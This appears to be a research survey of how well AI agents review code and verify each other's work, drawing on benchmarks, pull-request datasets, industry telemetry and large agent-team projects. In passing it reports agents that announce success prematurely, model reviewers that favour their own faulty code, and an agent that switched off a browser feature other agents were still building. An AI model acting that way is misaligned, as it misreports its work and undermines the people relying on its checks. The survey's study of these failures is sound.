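Agents are very good at finding planted bugs in short programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on Python and Java programs. The models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs. They rejected 3.7% of the correct ones when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked to explain and fix any bug. When they tried to fix a correct program, the new version failed its tests or did not run 29% of the time.

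Farrag repeated a study by Jin and Chen (2026), *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, in which older models given the longer prompt rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled correct. Farrag's newer models rejected 20.3% when scored the same way. Much of the remaining difference came from labelling errors, as many of the programs labelled correct had real defects that the reviewers had noticed.

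*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a chip-design language. Each pair had a correct and a buggy version of the same design. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but false-alarm rates ranged from under 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by language models. On 42 designs that also had an artificial bug, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones, so tests with artificial bugs probably overstate how well models catch real ones.

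Agents do far worse on errors that the author's own tests missed. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten leading models review code that agents had submitted as finished. For each of ten agents that wrote code, they collected 109 faulty programs and paired each with a correct program by the same agent for the same request. The reviewers could write and run tests but did not know which agent had written the code. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

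Seven of the ten models were lenient. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, caught 23% of the faulty programs and rejected 8% of the correct ones. The three GPT models were strict. GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of the faulty programs but rejected 58% of the correct ones, similar to the last reviewer in the table above.

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested automated review on 110 faulty programs that had passed the tests their author could see. One reading by a version of GPT-5.6 caught 10.7% of them. Rejecting a program if any of eight separate readings reported a serious fault caught 30.0%, but also rejected 16.0% of the correct programs. Twenty readings shared among three reviewers caught 48.2% of the faulty programs and rejected 36.0% of the correct ones.

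| Study | What the agents reviewed | Errors caught | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrag | Short programs with planted bugs | 99% | 4–6% |
| Mahmud | Chip designs, mostly with a weaker model's bugs | 74–100% | 2–59% |
| Dong, eight readings | Short programs that had passed visible tests | 30% | 16% |
| Cuadron and Gupta, lenient models | Code that agents had tested and submitted | Up to 23% | 1–8% |
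| Cuadron and Gupta, strict models | The same code | 45–60% | 42–58% |

Testing probably accounts for much of the difference. It removes the errors that are easiest to see, and Knight and Leveson suspected it had done so in their 27 programs. Reviewers may also be unable to see some of the remaining errors. In Dong's study, the first three reviewers never flagged 57 of the faulty programs in any reading. For 44 of these, two models later judged that the written requirements did not settle what the program should do.

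The hypothetical reviewer in the 100-part job catches 80% of errors. If the job's faulty parts had already passed their author's tests, a reviewer like Claude Opus 5.5 would raise end-to-end success from 37% to only about 46%. It would also produce about 34 false alarms for every error it caught.

### Reviews of real changes

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, compared agents with people on 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects. In half of the changes, a human reviewer had caught a bug before the change was merged into the main code. In the other half, reviewers missed the bug and somebody fixed it later. Claude Opus 5 identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, counting only its five top-ranked comments on each change.

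The agent therefore found 71.9% of the bugs overall, and people and the agent together would have found 82.1%. Human reviewers found 50%, but only because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed. The sample excludes bugs that nobody ever found. Detection fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two private company codebases, partly because finding the bugs there more often required knowledge of the wider project.

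The study did not measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and between a tenth and a seventh of them matched the known bug. Some of the others may have pointed to real bugs that nobody had recorded. In the Lucent inspections, 18% of the issues that human reviewers recorded were true defects, so humans also make many comments that don't identify true defects.

Models have improved quickly at this. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found 47.7% of the bugs in the same sample. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agents, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of 174 known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A developer who judges a reviewer by whether its comments seem sensible could easily overestimate how many defects it finds.

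People still notice many things that agents do not. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of files that contain instructions for agents working on a project. Three AI reviewers reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. The scoring was strict, but about a quarter of the human comments concerned something missing from the file, and noticing such omissions often requires experience of the project.

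### Whether a copy misses what its author missed

The reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment were often more lenient with their own code, even when they weren't told who had written it. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own faulty programs but only 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected far fewer of their own correct programs than of other models'. They therefore seem to have favored their own way of writing code in general, rather than overlooked particular mistakes.

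A copy of the model that wrote the code can still be a useful reviewer. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review the solutions. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Right before review | Right after review | Programs repaired | Programs broken |
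|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of the 33 programs it had got wrong, so it could detect most of its own mistakes. Claude repaired a few more of them, but using a different model as reviewer did not help when that model was weaker than the writer. The best arrangement was to have Claude write the program, which cost $0.23 per problem and gave slightly better results than having Claude review GPT-5.5's work at $0.44 per problem.

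Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. One review by Claude in a new session found 56 of the errors. A second such review found only 8 of the 94 errors the first had missed, whereas a review by GPT-5.4 found 29 of them.

This is weaker evidence for using a different model than it appears, because GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer. One GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together, and two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. The two companies' models also tended to miss the same errors. They had 65 missed errors in common, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent. The automatic keyword matching may have undercounted what Claude found, because Song's answer key was in Korean and many of the Claude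 reviews were in English.

Song also tested whether a reviewer should see the conversation in which the author did the work. Claude found 28% of the errors when it reviewed its work in the same session and 27% in a new one. The new session produced fewer false findings, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. A second round of review in the same session did clearly worse than a review in a new session. These comparisons are weak evidence, because the surviving records of the Claude reviews do not include the model's original output. Starting a new session takes little effort, though, and seems to do no harm.

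### Why more attempts can't make up for a weak check

A team can have an agent try again until its work passes a check. If the check never accepts wrong work, then with enough attempts the agent will solve any problem it has some chance of solving. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines what happens when the check is imperfect, as most test suites are.

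Under Aksu's rule for odds, if the agent tries until something passes, the odds that the accepted answer is right equal the odds that a single attempt is right, multiplied by the share of right answers that the check accepts and divided by the share of wrong answers that it accepts. These odds don't depend on the number of attempts. More attempts only make it more likely that some answer will pass.

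If tests accept every correct program and 10% of incorrect ones, an agent that retries until a program passes will end up with a correct one 91% of the time when each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct. On a harder problem, where each attempt has a 5% chance, it will end up with a correct program only 34% of the time. A weak agent therefore can't match a strong one by making more attempts unless the tests reject nearly all incorrect programs.

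*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, explains that an answer that passes a check is more likely to be wrong if passing took many attempts. If a check accepts all right answers and 1% of wrong ones, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong when half of the attempts pass, but about half are wrong when only one attempt in 50 passes.

Repeating the check and taking the majority verdict helps only if the check's errors are random. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives two examples with an agent that is right 40% of the time. In the first, the check has a 60% chance of accepting any right answer, and many repetitions raise the ceiling from 46% to 53%. In the second, the check always accepts 90% of the right answers and always rejects the other 10%. Repeating it still rejects that 10%, and makes it more likely to accept any wrong answer that a single check accepts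 more than half the time, so the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

Real reviewers seem closer to the second example. When Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts on each chip module, 93% to 94% of modules got the same verdict every time, and a majority vote did not improve accuracy.

Even when a check catches every mistake, agents may not fix them all. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that their work had failed, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 fixed 30% of their mistakes after one message and 54% to 59% after eight. One message that named the failing tests was about as effective as three that didn't.

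### One faulty member

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang and colleagues (2024) planted mistakes in agents' messages to see which teams could work despite them. They tested six systems on four kinds of task. Hierarchies, in which one agent directs two others that also talk to each other, lost 5.5% of their performance. The other two structures, which included chains and groups of peers, lost 10.5% and 23.7%.

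The result fits Kim and colleagues' finding that an orchestrator catches some of its workers' errors. But it comes from only six systems, which probably differed in more than their structure. Huang and colleagues also let agents challenge each other's output and added an inspector to correct messages, which recovered up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors. Natural errors might be harder to notice than planted ones, as they were in the Verilog experiment.

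Other researchers have tracked how agents adopt individual false statements. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines false consensus as adoption of a false statement that stays above a set level for several rounds. This excludes errors that a team briefly believes and then corrects.

A false statement spreads easily when nobody else can check it. In an example from *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), two agents had to agree on a route through a town, and only the second agent's map showed walls. The second agent swapped rows and columns when it listed the walls' coordinates, which put walls where there were none. The first agent corrected some other coordinates, but it could not check the walls against its own map and never questioned them. The pair planned their route around the misplaced walls.

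In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an error typically began as a false belief about the task. One agent passed it to another, and an agent then acted on it. The median run had 5 such recorded steps between the original error and the visible failure. In one set of runs, the median was 5 steps when the error was a made-up fact and 8.5 when it was a misread observation. That comparison covers only 35 runs.

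Errors can also spread through the code, without any messages. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents 280 series of 20 requests. Each request started a new conversation and used the code left by the previous request. After an unnoticed mistake, agents failed the next request 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when they attempted it on correct code. On average they completed 51% of the series. This rose to 59% when the researchers told them about each failure and allowed one repair.

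### What tests and proof checkers catch

Tests and other fixed checks don't pass work just because it looks right, but an AI reviewer can notice errors that they have no rule for. Dong compared an AI reviewer with a simple program that checked whether the numbers in research reports matched the results files and logs. The program flagged all 49 reports with a mismatch. It flagged none of 25 reports in which the same false result also appeared in the results files and logs, while the AI reviewer flagged 23 of them.

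The two kinds of check also complemented each other on 140 faulty pieces of scientific data. Fixed rules caught 92, the AI reviewer caught 65, and together they caught 112. The rules flagged none of the clean data, and the reviewer flagged 2.9% of it.

Tests lose much of their independence when an agent has to work out what they should require. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the request alone, and a correct program by a human developer passed only 30% to 56% of these test suites. The models that reviewed finished code ran their own tests in at least 94% of reviews and still did little better than chance. Aksu's result about reviewers who all look at the same evidence was a reason to run a program instead of rereading it, but running it adds little if the expected answers come from the same misreading of the request.

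Test suites can also be faulty. In one of the benchmarks that Farrag audited, the test code defined its checks but never ran them, so 252 buggy programs passed.

A proof checker such as Lean covers every possible input, while a test suite covers only some. But it checks only the statement somebody has written down. It would accept a proof that the drone's parachute opens whenever the height reading falls below 100, whether the sensor reports feet or metres, so somebody still has to compare that statement with what the drone is supposed to do.

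## Records of agent failures and of agents' code contributions

Researchers chose the tasks in the experiments above to answer particular questions, and sometimes planted the errors. Logs of ordinary runs show what goes wrong without a researcher's intervention, but they usually lack a comparison group. For example, if an agent ignored a colleague's message in 60 of 100 failed runs and also in 60 of 100 successful runs, someone who read only the failed runs could mistake ignored messages for the main cause of failure.

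Studies of logs often leave out successful runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which classifies misunderstandings between deliberating agents, covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer. All 95 of Wang and colleagues' runs also failed.

### Fourteen types of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are ready-made programs for building agent teams. In one of them, ChatDev, agents play the staff of a small software company. Experts read traces, described what had gone wrong and sorted the problems into 14 types, which form three groups:

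| Group | Share of recorded failures | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | An agent repeats a finished step, ignores a requirement or doesn't know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | An agent drifts off the task, doesn't ask about something unclear or acts against its own reasoning |
| Verification | 24% | The team stops too early, or its checks are missing or wrong |

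In one trace, a supervisor agent asked a second agent to log in to a phone app and gave it a username in the wrong format. The second agent had the right format but did not tell the supervisor, and the login failed. The case resembles the CooperBench pair that never agreed on what "CA" and "ca" should mean. But such withheld information made up less than 1% of the recorded failures.

The group names are also imprecise. About 13 of the 32 percentage points for misalignment come from agents whose actions did not match their reasoning, which can happen just as easily to an agent working alone.

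The human annotators agreed well with each other (kappa 0.88). Kappa has a maximum of 1 and corrects for chance in the same way as Goel and colleagues' similarity score. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled most of the traces, and its agreement with people was lower, at 0.77.

The shares are less reliable than the agreement suggests. An earlier version of the paper put them at 42%, 37% and 21%. Other researchers also categorize failures differently, so percentages from different schemes can't be compared. CooperBench's categories were wrong expectations, broken commitments and failed communication, while *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a scheme that covers only faulty handovers and sorts them into four types.

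Most of the traces come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may have a different mix of failures. The traces also do not show whether a single agent would have done better. It could not have failed because another agent withheld a username format, but it could still have repeated steps, missed requirements or stopped too early.

### Finding the agent at fault

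To repair a team of agents, a developer needs to know which agent went wrong and when. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well people and models can identify both. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Blame under this definition is partly a convention, because fixing any one of several mistakes might have prevented the failure. In the drone program, changing the units in either half would have saved the parachute, so the blame falls on whichever engineer chose units first.

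The researchers collected 184 logs in which teams of agents had failed to answer questions, many of which required searching the web. Three experts identified the decisive errors by reading the logs, without rerunning anything. This took them 84 hours in total, or almost half an hour per log, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements.

GPT-4o then read the same logs in three ways. The table shows average accuracy across two kinds of team, one built by an algorithm and one by hand:

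| Method | Found the right agent | Found the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 21% | 12% |
| Reading the whole log at once | 54% | 9% |
| Reading one step at a time until an error appears | 32% | 14% |
| Repeatedly choosing the half that contains the error | 41% | 14% |

The study's two headline results, 53.5% for finding the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, come from different methods. Reading the whole log was the best way to find the agent but worse than guessing for finding the step. The algorithm's teams had logs of at most ten steps, which makes a guess more likely to be right. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method found the right step very rarely, if at all. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not do consistently better than GPT-4o.

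Totals of verdicts across many logs were more useful than single verdicts. In the hand-built team, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as most often at fault. A developer could use such totals to decide which agent's work to review, much as an engineering manager relies on a colleague's reputation.

Later methods do better. Abduct, Act, Predict (2025) has the model work out what would have followed if a suspect step had gone right. It found the right step in about 47% of the algorithm's logs and 29% of the others. But *DCFA* (2026), which introduces another method, still describes why and how agent systems go off course as a critical research gap. Wang and colleagues' finding that errors tend to start early in a run therefore deserves some caution, since they relied on a model to locate the errors.

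### Pull requests written by agents

GitHub's records of pull requests include both accepted and rejected work, while failure logs leave out accepted work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of these and Claude Code only 1.4%, so an average over this subset mostly describes Codex.

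Acceptance rates depend on which pull requests are counted. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports an average of 83% for Codex and 45% for GitHub Copilot. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) uses the same dataset but reports 68% for Copilot, counting only closed pull requests on which somebody other than the creator had commented. Excluding open pull requests could by itself produce a gap this large. If a project's maintainers have merged 45 of 100 pull requests, rejected 21 and not yet decided on 34, the acceptance rate is 45% of the total but 68% of those with a decision.

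*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that maintainers of projects with at least 500 stars merged 61% of 11,048 closed pull requests from agents.

These figures are weak evidence of which agent is best. Copilot opens a pull request after a maintainer assigns it a problem, while Devin, another coding agent, can look for tasks in the code. The agents also entered the dataset at different times, and some types of change are easier to get accepted. For example, maintainers accepted 92% of Codex's changes to documentation.

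Comparing agents with people requires the same developers and projects on both sides. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) came close to this by examining 567 pull requests that developers had produced with Claude Code in 157 projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of these, compared with 91% of pull requests that the same developers had written themselves. Of the merged Claude Code pull requests, 54.9% went in without changes, which is about 46% of all 567. The developers could correct or discard the agent's work before submitting it, so the 83.8% measures developers working with an agent and probably overstates how often the agent's work alone would be accepted.

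Maintainers also reject pull requests for reasons other than errors. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which most of the manually examined rejections came from abandoned reviews, duplicated work, and failed builds or tests. In another study, most rejected pull requests had no comments on specific lines. Some of this code may have been good but rejected because nobody had time to read it. An acceptance rate therefore doesn't show the reviewers' catch rate or false-alarm rate.

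*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and Abrar, 2026) examined 7,416 comments that review bots left on 4,532 pull requests by agents. The relevance, clarity and concision of the comments had no meaningful association with whether maintainers accepted the work or how long they took. The researchers did not grade the comments for correctness, which might matter more. The tests of Gemini Code Assist showed that comments can be useful even when they miss most of the defects.

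Review times are just as hard to interpret. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) measures the time from when a pull request is opened until it is merged or closed. A change that waits six days for a ten-minute review is therefore recorded as taking six days. A long delay can be due to difficult code or a busy maintainer.

These data are least useful for the most important question about reliability, which is whether agents' accepted code later causes more trouble than people's. The smaller part of AIDev contains reviews, edits and decisions, but not the faults users discover afterwards. To count those faults, researchers would have to trace each later bug fix back to the change that caused it. They would then have to compare agents' changes with people's changes of similar size and difficulty.

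AIDev also provides very little information about teams of agents. It attributes each pull request to a single product and does not record whether several agents worked on it. According to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, the dataset does not distinguish agents that acted on their own from those that a person invoked. The 33,596 pull requests came from 1,797 developers, or about 19 each, so they mostly show what people do with an agent's help.

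### What developers report

Companies see more of what happens after a merge than researchers who study pull requests do. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group at Google, runs the best-known survey of their experience. The survey covers throughput (how quickly teams deliver changes) and instability (how often those changes cause failures or need repair).

In DORA's 2024 survey, respondents who used more AI reported lower throughput and higher instability. In its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), with nearly 5,000 respondents, AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with higher instability. DORA's lead, quoted in TechTarget's *Google DORA*, said the gain was "not a huge improvement". The 2025 survey is still the newest because DORA decided not to run one in 2026, according to Circei (2026), who heads a company that sells engineering metrics.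 DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) explains how to calculate the financial return on AI tools and is not based on a new survey.

DORA's results are associations between survey answers. Teams that adopt AI early may differ from other teams in many ways. Respondents also have to estimate how often their team's releases fail, and such estimates can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but there is no particular reason to think that people have become better at making these estimates.

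Survey answers can also change for reasons that have little to do with output. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The models improved over that year, so perhaps developers had started counting the time they spent on corrections, or had forgotten how long the work used to take. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output.

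### What company records show

Telemetry, the data that software collects automatically as people work, avoids the problem of memory. Faros, which sells a platform for such data, published two years of records from 22,000 developers in 2026. It compared periods when teams used AI least with periods when they used it most:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed | +34% |
| Pull requests merged | +16% |
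| Production incidents per pull request | +243% |
| Code churn (code that developers soon rewrite or delete) | +861% |

With a 243% increase in incidents per pull request, a team that had one incident per 100 pull requests would now have 3.4. Since the team also merges 16% more pull requests, it would have about four times as many total incidents. If each incident takes a few days to repair, the 34% gain in tasks could easily disappear. A change that brings down the service should not count towards the team productivity multiplier.

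However, Faros compared different periods, and over two years a company may also gain customers, release riskier products or start to record incidents more carefully. Percentage increases also look large when the starting level is low. For these reasons, 243% is a poor estimate of the effect of AI alone. The increase in incidents still fits DORA's finding on instability, and the agreement between two such different methods makes it more believable that reliability suffers.

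*Don't Panic* (Meiss, 2026) cites an analysis by the company CircleCI of 28 million automated build-and-test runs, in which average throughput rose 59% in a year. Nearly all of the increase came from the top 5% of teams. The median team gained 4%, and the bottom quarter gained nothing.

Faros's figures from 2025 suggest that some of the extra work gets stuck in review. *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, published by Faros, found that developers with AI assistants completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but their organisations delivered no faster. (Other articles often credit these numbers to DORA.) Faros also found that pull requests took 91% longer to get through review. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, describes a report by the toolmaker JetBrains in which teams complained of the same pressure on reviewers.

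Faster writing helps so little here because review still takes as long as before, an instance of Amdahl's law. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and two hours to review. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from eight hours to three, a speedup of 2.7 times. Even if the agent wrote instantly, the speedup could not exceed four times. A reviewer with 20 hours a week can also review only ten such changes in that time, however many the agents submit.

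None of these company figures isolates teams of agents. They mix autocomplete, chatbots and single agents, nearly always with a person in charge. A team of agents that submits its work to the same reviewers would sooner reach the limit of what those reviewers can check. A company could then hire more reviewers, let agents do more of the checking at their current catch rates, or have its engineers read less carefully. Less careful reading may already account for some of the incidents.

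## Reports from large agent teams

Company statistics can't isolate the effect of teams of agents, but some developers have described single projects on which they ran many agents at once. They explain how the team divided the work and checked the results, and what people still had to do.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's web research system, described in June 2025, is the only team in this section with a single-agent comparison. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 divided each question among workers running Claude Sonnet 4, usually three to five at a time. On an internal test, the team scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, so if the maximum score is 100%, the single agent scored at most 53%.

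One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched for them one after another and failed. The team divided the search among its workers, which is easy because each company's board can be looked up separately.

The test did not limit the team and the single agent to the same number of tokens. A team typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, and Anthropic thinks that teams work mainly because they use more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Teams also use the extra tokens to work faster. Each worker could use three or more tools at once, so a team could run at least nine searches at the same time, which cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

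A test suite can't check whether a research report is correct, so Anthropic had a language model score each report for accuracy, citations, completeness and source quality. People who tried the system noticed a problem that the automatic scoring had missed. The system tended to choose low-quality websites that rank highly in searches over academic papers.

In early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system, the lead agent started 50 workers for simple questions, and agents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist and distracted each other with updates. Anthropic's engineers responded by adding team sizes to the lead agent's instructions: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten for complex research. They considered most programming a poor fit for agent teams because fewer parts of it can be done in parallel.

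### A C compiler by 16 agents

By early 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had used a team of 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the project, whose goal was to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

The team had no orchestrator. Each agent copied the code from a shared Git repository, chose a problem and claimed it by adding a text file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another. After finishing, an agent merged its work with the other agents' and deleted the file. Then a new session began, with no memory except the notes in the repository. A few agents had ongoing jobs, such as removing duplicated code.

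Carlini wrote none of the compiler and put most of the effort into tests, because agents with a poor verifier would have solved the wrong problem. At first, each agent could work on a different failing test, as there were hundreds of separate ones. When the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program.

This arrangement stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is one large task with one outcome. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

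Carlini got the agents working separately again by using GCC, an established compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share of the files correctly. If the kernel failed, the agent could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down which ones caused the failure.

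Suppose the kernel has 1,000 files and the new compiler gets ten of them wrong. Every agent that runs a full build hits the same failure. If each agent instead uses the new compiler on only 100 random files, its selection contains one bad file on average, and different agents will mostly find different bugs. An agent can then find a single bad file in about seven builds by repeatedly halving the set of suspect files. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the new compiler, and finding those pairs required another technique.

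The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. It produced a compiler of 100,000 lines that could build a working Linux for three types of processor. Carlini thinks that writing the compiler by hand would have cost far more. However, it is no replacement for GCC. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC produces with every optimisation switched off. It also needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own code for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32.

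Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic tests to block such changes, but attempts to fix the remaining faults kept breaking other parts of the program. Carlini attributes this to the limits of the model. The previous version, Opus 4.5, had written a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. More agents would therefore probably not have helped much.

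### Cursor's browser and the arrangements it abandoned

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used far more agents to build a web browser from scratch. The engineer in charge published two accounts in 2026. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, gives the results, and Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains which arrangements failed on the way:

| Arrangement | What went wrong |
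|---|---|
| One agent, told repeatedly to keep going | It lost track of the work and announced success too early |
| Several agents, started by hand from a plan | They couldn't communicate or comment on the project as a whole |
| Equal agents that claimed tasks in a shared file | They waited for the file and avoided hard tasks |
| A planner, a lead, workers and a judge | The slowest worker held up each round, and the plan was too rigid |
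| A lead that planned and supervised continuously | It had too many jobs, and sometimes stopped starting workers |
| An extra agent that merged everyone's work | Hundreds of workers had to wait for it |

With the shared file, 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three, because an agent had to lock the file before changing it and the others then had to wait. If each agent holds the lock for a share s of its working time, at most 1/s agents can work at once, so Lin's figures would fit a value of s between a third and a half. Carlini's agents had a separate lock for each task, so a lock affected only agents that wanted the same task.

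Doing without locks reduced the waiting, but agents still made small, safe changes because none of them was responsible for the whole browser.

In the arrangement that worked, a planner at the top divided the browser into areas and gave some of them to other planners, which could divide them further. Each worker took one task, used its own copy of the code and did not communicate with other workers. When it finished, it sent the planner a report that included any concerns and departures from the plan. *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview by Willison (2026), reports that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. Most of their changes did not conflict, because the planners had given them separate parts. Lin wrote the instructions before each run and, once it started, could stop the agents but not steer them.

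The agents wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week. When Lin demonstrated the browser, it displayed GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, though a little slowly. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, did not work because one agent had switched it off while others were still writing that part of the browser. Cursor did not intend the browser for public use.

Lin says Cursor's experiments used trillions of tokens, but doesn't give a price. In the interview, a display showed that one machine had read about 12.9 billion tokens after 46 hours, over six times as many as Carlini's whole team read in two weeks.

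Lin deliberately let agents submit work with small errors. When every change had to be perfect, one typing mistake could stop the whole team, and many agents would get in each other's way trying to fix it. Suppose the team makes 1,000 changes an hour, 2% of them break something, and each repair takes 15 minutes. If everybody has to stop for each repair, an hour of work causes five hours of waiting. If they keep working, the number of open errors stays at about five. But the code is then free of errors less than 1% of the time, so somebody has to take a copy and fix it before release, as Lin recommends.

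This works for errors that the agents soon notice, such as code that doesn't compile. They were slower to notice code that used up memory or froze, and Lin had to add tools to handle these faults. The underlying design of the first version also could not grow into a full browser. Lin blames the original instructions, and no worker with a single task could correct the design.

Lin reports that the system's token output grows in proportion to its size, but a team productivity multiplier counts accepted work, not tokens. The number of changes is also a poor measure. Lin gives a peak of about 1,000 changes an hour, but the project had nearly 30,000 when Willison wrote about it. Even if they were all made in one week, the average was about 180 an hour.

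In another Cursor experiment, agents replaced the framework behind the company's own product. They added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000 in just over three weeks. The code passed the automatic checks but still needed careful review. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 13 working weeks to read the new lines.

### The first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

A mathematical proof written in Lean does not need that kind of line-by-line reading. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and it was 129 pages long. A Lean version also has to include the steps that mathematicians skip and proofs of the earlier results they cite.

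In September 2026, Anthropic announced that dozens of agents had written such a version in 11 days. *Prove2Me* (2026), by DAPLab, the Columbia University group that built the platform, reports that in the early attempts that failed, the agents lost track of the project and duplicated work.

The platform, Prove2Me, keeps a graph of statements. An agent can split a hard statement into smaller ones and prove the hard one assuming the smaller ones are true. The platform marks the hard statement as proved once all the smaller ones have proofs too. Other agents can look up which statements are ready to work on. Each statement has its own file, so agents seldom need to edit the same one. A search function helps them find existing results.

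Lean doesn't prevent all wasted effort in this scheme. If an agent splits a statement into pieces and one of them is false, Lean will still accept the argument that relies on it, and the team will notice only when nobody can prove that piece. Other agents therefore usually checked each statement before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones.

These reviews also missed errors. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the last day a reviewer passed a false statement, and a second agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about. That evening, another agent's objection led a reviewer to find a mistake in its own approval of a different statement. In both cases, two copies of the same model reached different verdicts. These are only anecdotes, but they fit the earlier evidence that a second check is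 worth more when it uses a different method.

The people involved wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally set priorities, for example by asking for one of the main intermediate theorems "to be done soon".

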